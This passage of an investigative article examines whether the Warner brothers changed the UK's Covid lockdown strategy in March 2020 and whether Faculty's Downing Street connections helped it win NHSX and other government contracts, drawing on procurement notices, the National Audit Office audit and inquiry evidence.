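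They also differ about how the meeting ended. Ben recalls a decision to move to suppression, with which Johnson broadly agreed. Marc recalls that a change was very likely, but that Johnson wanted to consult Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, first. Cummings recalls Johnson asking why Hancock, Whitty and Vallance were not telling him this. Johnson next met Vallance and Whitty, on Sunday, which best fits Marc's account.

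### Did the brothers change the strategy?

On Saturday morning, before the whiteboard went into the study, Vallance had already emailed Edmunds, Ferguson and their colleague Graham Medley to say he wanted "to push for faster action", and they broadly agreed. At 3.36 on Sunday morning Ferguson told Vallance and Whitty that keeping intensive care within its limits would require, as a minimum, closing schools and universities and cutting contacts outside home and work by at least 75 per cent. McLean sent SAGE a graph that day almost identical to the one Ben had drawn. At the afternoon meeting Vallance urged a lockdown, and he later received a message that the health department and the Cabinet Office were "incandescent" with him.

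Vallance does not accept that the strategy changed. He says the aim was always to keep the epidemic within what the NHS could treat, and that mitigation and suppression were only tools for doing so. In his view, the direction had been clear since early February, and Ferguson's report of 16 March brought it into sharp focus. Cummings argues, convincingly, that if lockdown was simply the next step in the existing plan, it is hard to explain why two departments were so angry when Vallance proposed it. The aim may have stayed the same, but the government had been preparing for an epidemic that would fill the hospitals many times over.

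There is less evidence for crediting the brothers with the science. Cummings says officials asked SAGE to model a lockdown only after Ben spoke to Vallance on 13 and 14 March. Ben says Ferguson's work of 15 March was the first modelling of such strict measures that he knows of. But a paper by Edmunds's group on short, severe lockdowns is dated 11 March. Ben's phone call may have prompted some of Ferguson's work, but Ferguson told him the change came because the NHS had become more definite that it could not cope.

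The brothers probably got the argument to Johnson sooner and in a plainer form. Vallance and Whitty had seen him earlier that Saturday, and the official note of that meeting is about timing, with measures possibly needed sooner than planned. An hour or two later the Warners and Cummings told him that the plan itself would fail. He would very likely have heard this from Vallance on Sunday anyway, so they may have gained a day. They may have gained more if the briefing made him readier to listen, since by Cummings's account Johnson wavered again on 18 and 19 March.

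Infections were doubling every few days, so even a day mattered. In November 2025 the inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have meant 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. It also thought that voluntary measures before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's summary of its findings, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, blames misleading assurances from the health department, among other things, and concludes that it was already too late when the government first considered a mandatory lockdown. The BBC reported that the inquiry also found that the scientific experts had not advised abandoning containment by 12 March because they did not know how far the virus had spread. Whitty had wanted to wait for the World Health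 Organization to accept that there was a pandemic, which the inquiry called "the wrong approach".

Those findings support the brothers' complaint that nobody had tested the plan properly. They also mean the whiteboard could have had only a limited effect. On 16 March Johnson asked people to avoid pubs and unnecessary contact, but he did not order them to stay at home until 23 March, nine days after the meeting in his study.

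## Did Faculty's connections win it public contracts?

On 23 March 2020, the day Johnson ordered the lockdown, Faculty began a £264,000 contract to track the pandemic's effect on British business. It was already working for NHSX, and within three weeks it had won two larger contracts. No published document shows that Cummings or Ben Warner steered any of this work to the company. But the departments recorded so little about why they chose Faculty that this is hard to rule out.

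### The contracts and the press totals

The dispute centres on four contracts from early 2020. The NHSX and housing ministry notices are on Contracts Finder (2020), the government's public register. Tussell, a company that sells data on public spending, provides a copy of the business department's notice, *Advanced analytics taskforce 2019* (2020).

| Client | Value | Awarded | Work | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
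| NHSX | £930,000 | 13 February 2020 | Support for its AI Lab, then Covid-19 | Framework call-off |
| Business department | £264,000 | 20 March 2020 | Tools to track the effect on firms | Not given |
| NHSX | £2,331,398 | 1 April 2020 | Covid-19 data | Framework call-off |
| Housing ministry | £400,000 | 9 April 2020 | Data scientists for its Covid-19 response | Framework call-off |

Both NHSX contracts were orders, known as call-offs, under a framework called G-Cloud. A framework is a list of suppliers that have already agreed terms with the government. A department buying through G-Cloud does not have to publish a tender, but it must record how it chose the supplier.

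Press counts of Faculty's government contracts vary widely. The New World's *AI firm hired by Vote Leave wins seven government contracts* repeated a Guardian count from May 2020 of seven contracts in 18 months, worth more than £280,000. That figure is too low if the seven included both the business department's contract and a £250,000 review of how government could adopt AI. By June the Guardian had counted at least nine contracts since 2018, worth at least £1.6 million. In July The Week put the total at £3 million, and The Independent later reported at least 13 contracts.

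The counts cover different periods, and more contracts became public over time. The housing ministry published its notice on 27 May, and the government released the £930,000 NHSX contract in June. Adding that contract to the June total gives about £2.5 million, or £2.7 million with VAT, which explains most of the rise to £3 million. The larger NHSX contract only appeared on the register in September, so the July total almost certainly excluded it. The four contracts alone in the table total £3.9 million, although these are contract values and the departments may have spent less.

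Accounts of the £400,000 contract also differ on who awarded it and how. Some name the Department of Health, but the notice on Contracts Finder (2020) lists the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government as the buyer. According to Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data*, the ministry asked no other firm to bid because the usual rules had been relaxed because of the pandemic. Paul, in *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty*, describes a competitive round in which Faculty was the only competitor.

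The official category, a framework call-off, covers both small competitions and direct purchases. The deadline was noon on 8 April, the award came the next day, and Faculty priced its proposal at its G-Cloud rates. The contract was most likely a direct award, meaning that nobody else bid, but the ministry could have made it in ordinary times without an emergency waiver.

In its proposal, *Supporting COVID-19 Response* (2020), Faculty offered to analyse written reports on how local areas were coping and to check social media posts for signs of public concern. It planned to assign the equivalent of 2.7 full-time staff for two weeks and 3.9 after that. If the ministry spent all £400,000 over the three months at those staffing levels, it paid about £1,650 per person per working day. That is high by civil service standards but not unusual for specialist consultants.

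### The NHSX competition

Marc Warner told the Covid Inquiry that Faculty won its first NHSX contract "through open competition". He said the competition took place in December 2019, Faculty won in January and the parties signed on 13 February. His brother Ben started at Number 10 on 13 December, the same month as the competition, which gives their critics a reason to ask about the timing.

The official notice differs from Marc's account in two ways. The contract was a framework call-off, open only to firms already on G-Cloud, so "open competition" is too broad a description even if several of them bid. The notice also gives a closing date of 20 November 2019. If that is right, the bids were in three weeks before the general election, while Ben was still at Hanbury.

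However, the closing date may not be reliable. Contracts Finder (2020) lists 28 January 2020 as the closing date for NHSX's £2.3 million contract, but the contract file is titled "COVID-19 DataCell", and NHSX could hardly have sought bids for a Covid data project in January. The date may come from an earlier procurement exercise, or somebody may have filled in the form carelessly.

If Marc's dates are right, Ben could have been in Number 10 while NHSX was judging the bids. That would have given him an opportunity to interfere, but it is not evidence that he did. He had no authority over NHSX, spent much of January on HS2, and does not appear in any published record of the decision. The November date would not rule out influence either, because Cummings had been in Number 10 since July. The best evidence would be a list of the other bidders and the scores NHSX gave them.

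The contract was originally to build up NHSX's ability to use artificial intelligence. On 3 March 2020 Marc met Matthew Gould, the head of NHSX, and offered more help. Gould accepted, and Faculty began work on Covid under the existing terms. It assigned its chief executive, chief technology officer, director of AI and director of health to the work full time. Using a supplier already under contract was a sensible way to save time.

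In a 2021 New Statesman profile, *Without Marc Warner “thousands would be dead”*, Williams wrote instead that Downing Street enlisted Faculty to build the NHS dashboard. The contracts support Marc's version, since NHSX was the client. But Marc, whose company was a supplier, was working unusually close to Number 10. NHSX asked him to help organise a meeting there on 11 March at which Johnson asked other technology companies for help.

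The £2.3 million contract followed on 1 April. Marc says that by then hardly anyone in Britain knew the NHS's data in as much detail as Faculty, because the company had seen how different officials counted the same things. This is a good innocent explanation for choosing Faculty again, but Faculty gained that knowledge through the earlier NHSX contract, so the explanation depends on the first award.

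### What Faculty built for the NHS

Faculty's first Covid job was the data store, which brought together figures from across the health service, such as hospital occupancy. Palantir, an American data company, also worked on it, as did Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Much of the work was agreeing on definitions. A patient who enters intensive care at 11 p.m., after the doctors' rounds, might count towards that day's total or the next day's. Either is reasonable, but people using the figures in a fast-moving crisis need to know which method was used.

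The Early Warning System used data like these to forecast how many Covid patients each hospital in England would admit and what kind of bed they would need. Staff could compare past forecasts with what had happened, and each new forecast came with an explanation. This mattered because a rise in cases caused by spread inside a hospital calls for better hygiene, while a rise caused by spread in the surrounding area might call for local restrictions. Marc says that around 1,000 NHS staff had access, and that directors used the system daily to decide when to move patients and where to send ventilators.

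Keith Willett, who ran the NHS's Covid response, said the forecasts showed his team likely problems one to two weeks ahead. Faculty collected his comments for a case study, so they are partly marketing. An unnamed person who had worked with the company told Williams that its models were more useful than those from McKinsey or Accenture, and called the system "a tremendous, phenomenal bit of work". These testimonials are weak evidence of the forecasts' accuracy, but they show that people who relied on the system valued it.

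Other projects had less effect. Faculty recruited data scientists from Goldman Sachs to build an economic model to run alongside an Oxford simulation of the epidemic, but Marc does not think the economic model was widely used. He also could not say in 2020 how the business department was using the tools Faculty had built for it.

### Patient data

Privacy campaigners objected to the NHS work almost as soon as they learned of it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The tech firms getting their hands on NHS patient data* (2020) reported fears of a data "free-for-all", because the government had relaxed the rules on passing patient information to companies working on the pandemic. Critics also thought the companies would gain a commercial advantage from the crisis.

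The government released the contracts in June 2020, hours before the news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove were due to take the government to court. openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals* reported that the original terms gave Faculty and Palantir intellectual property rights in what they built and let them train their models on the work. Government lawyers said a later amendment had fixed this for Faculty. According to Foxglove's *BREAKTHROUGH*, the amendment came after Foxglove's first freedom of information request, and the government had not released the amended contract.

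A Faculty spokesman said the company itself had asked for the change, to make clear that it would gain no commercial benefit from the software and that the NHS alone controlled the intellectual property. Both accounts may be true, since Faculty could have asked for the change after learning of the request. The campaigners were right about the original terms.

Marc said in a 2020 interview, which Faculty put on its website, that the company kept no client data and had no access to personal data in its NHS work because it did not need any. But two weeks after the release, openDemocracy's *Fresh concerns over privacy and profit in NHS COVID data deals* reported experts' warnings that someone could re-identify patients from the data. Removing names is often not enough to prevent this, because a rare illness, a date of admission and a hospital may together identify one person. Under British law,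 records that replace names with codes still count as personal data if someone can link them back to individuals.

Marc's answer therefore holds for totals such as the number of occupied beds, but it is less clear whether it holds for individual records. He told the inquiry that Faculty helped design a national database of chest scans from Covid patients, with the patients' identities replaced by codes, and led a programme that tested four AI tools on it. He did not say whether Faculty's staff could see the scans.

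### The audit

In November 2020 the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, published its *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*. It covered more than 8,600 contracts worth £18 billion, and the auditors looked closely at 20 that seemed risky, often because of press reports or complaints. Three of the 20 were Faculty's contracts with the business department, the housing ministry and NHSX, the last worth £2.3 million.

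The National Audit Office said in the press notice for its report, *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, that two of the three Faculty contracts had no record of anyone considering conflicts of interest. LBC's *Deals examined by National Audit Office as part of coronavirus contracts probe* (2020) reported that the exception was NHSX, which had considered conflicts and found none. But NHSX had no record of why it chose Faculty, according to Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020). NHSX officials told Digital Health that the health department had awarded the contract and that due process had been followed.

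The £930,000 contract was not among the three audited, so the audit did not test Marc's claim that Faculty won it in a competition. The auditors found that ministers with possible conflicts had declared them properly, and found no evidence that those ministers took part in awarding or managing the three contracts. These findings cover only ministers, so they do not clear Ben Warner and Cummings, who were special advisers at Number 10.

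The late publication of some of Faculty's contracts is weaker grounds for suspicion. Official guidance was to publish within 90 days. NHSX took about five months to publish the £2.3 million contract and more than nine to publish the £930,000 one. That was poor, but only a quarter of the government's contracts above £25,000 met the target, and the business department and the housing ministry both published their Faculty contracts on time.

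### Family, shares and the ethics centre

Marc told the inquiry that his brother's job was not a conflict of interest under civil service policy. He says he disclosed it anyway, informally as soon as he started work and formally on 1 April 2020. The £2.3 million contract was awarded the same day, so the formal disclosure was probably part of its paperwork.

If NHSX knew about Ben, it is odd that it recorded no potential conflict of interest, because the head of a supplier had a brother advising the prime minister on data. NHSX would have protected itself and Faculty better by recording the relationship and explaining why Ben had no part in the decision. The business department and the housing ministry should have done the same.

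Lord Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister, owned £90,000 of shares in Faculty when it won the three contracts that the auditors examined. He oversaw the Government Digital Service and was responsible for supporting Covid procurement across government. He had declared the shares in the House of Lords register, and the auditors found no evidence that he was involved in the contracts.

The National Audit Office noted that the codes for ministers covered conflicts of interest within a single department but not duties that ran across several, as Agnew's did. The Cabinet Office's commercial check applied only to contracts of £10 million or more, and all of Faculty's were worth far less. However, Ben Warner told the inquiry that the Government Digital Service also oversaw technology projects through spending controls, so Agnew's responsibilities could have brought him closer to this kind of contract.

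His financial stake was small. If his shares were worth £90,000 when investors valued Faculty at £80 million in 2019, he owned about 0.1 per cent of it. His share of the £2.3 million contract would have been about £2,600 even if every pound had been profit. If £90,000 was instead the price he paid earlier, his stake may have been larger. The auditors say he relinquished the shares on 23 August 2020, while The Independent says he put them into a blind trust. An owner who puts shares into a blind trust gives up control of them but still receives any profit.

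The Guardian also reported in July 2020 that a Faculty executive was on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, when the centre hired the company. Faculty said he recused himself from the decision. Recusal is the normal remedy and is better than disclosure alone, but a board member may still know what an organisation wants before outside bidders do.

### Hanbury and Public First

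Cummings did intervene directly in another pandemic contract. On 20 March 2020 he emailed the senior civil servant responsible for contracts to ask for immediate approval of a budget for Hanbury Strategy. If anybody in the Cabinet Office "whines", he wrote, they should be told that he had "ordered it" from the prime minister. Hanbury got £580,000 without competition, according to the Morning Star's *Cummings gets former Vote Leave colleague a £580K Covid contract*.

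The polling contract went to Ben Warner's last employer, Hanbury, where he had worked on polling until December 2019. Improving Number 10's use of polls was meant to be part of his new job. The email is strong evidence of what Cummings did, but it does not establish what Ben did.

The Cabinet Office gave a similar contract, for focus groups, to Public First, whose founders had long known Cummings. In June 2021 the High Court found that officials' failure to consider other firms created an appearance of bias. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in January 2022. It held that a fair-minded person who understood how urgent the work was would not suspect bias just because officials had not compared suppliers or recorded their reasons.

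On that reasoning, NHSX's missing record for the £2.3 million contract would probably not be enough to show bias in law. The £930,000 contract is different because NHSX awarded it before the emergency, when it had time to follow proper procedure.

No email like the one about Hanbury has emerged for Faculty, which counts in the company's favour. The absence of one would be stronger evidence if someone had challenged a Faculty award in court, because litigation can force the government to disclose internal messages. The campaigners who threatened to sue over the NHS data wanted the contracts published, and they got them before the case began.

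### Faculty's answer

Marc Warner rejects suggestions of cronyism. He points out that the company was working for the government, and that he had a seat on the AI Council, before Johnson took office. The Home Office projects Faculty was best known for date from those years. Its first NHS project was earlier still, in March 2015, when a Faculty trainee studied patients' experience of GP surgeries. Marc Warner said in 2020 that about 80 per cent of the company's work was for private clients. He later told Williams that private work was often more lucrative and drew less scrutiny.

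This history shows that Faculty could win public work without connections in Number 10, but it does not explain why the sums rose so sharply in 2020, when the company won £3.9 million of contracts in eight weeks. The pandemic is the obvious explanation. The health department awarded £1.1 billion of contracts in 2019-20, but it and its national bodies awarded £16.2 billion between January and July 2020 in response to Covid. Most of that went on protective equipment, so the increase is only loosely comparable to Faculty's. Still, a firm already working on NHS data was bound to be in demand.

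Faculty also kept winning contracts after Cummings left. In January 2021 it won one worth £2.4 million, according to Contracts Finder (2021), although Ben Warner was still in Number 10 at the time. In January 2026, under a Labour government, the housing ministry awarded it £4.5 million to help run AI pilots, according to Contracts Finder (2026). By then Warner and Cummings had both been out of Downing Street for more than four years. The 2026 contract is therefore better evidence that departments wanted Faculty for its work, though the company's experience in 2020 must have helped it win.
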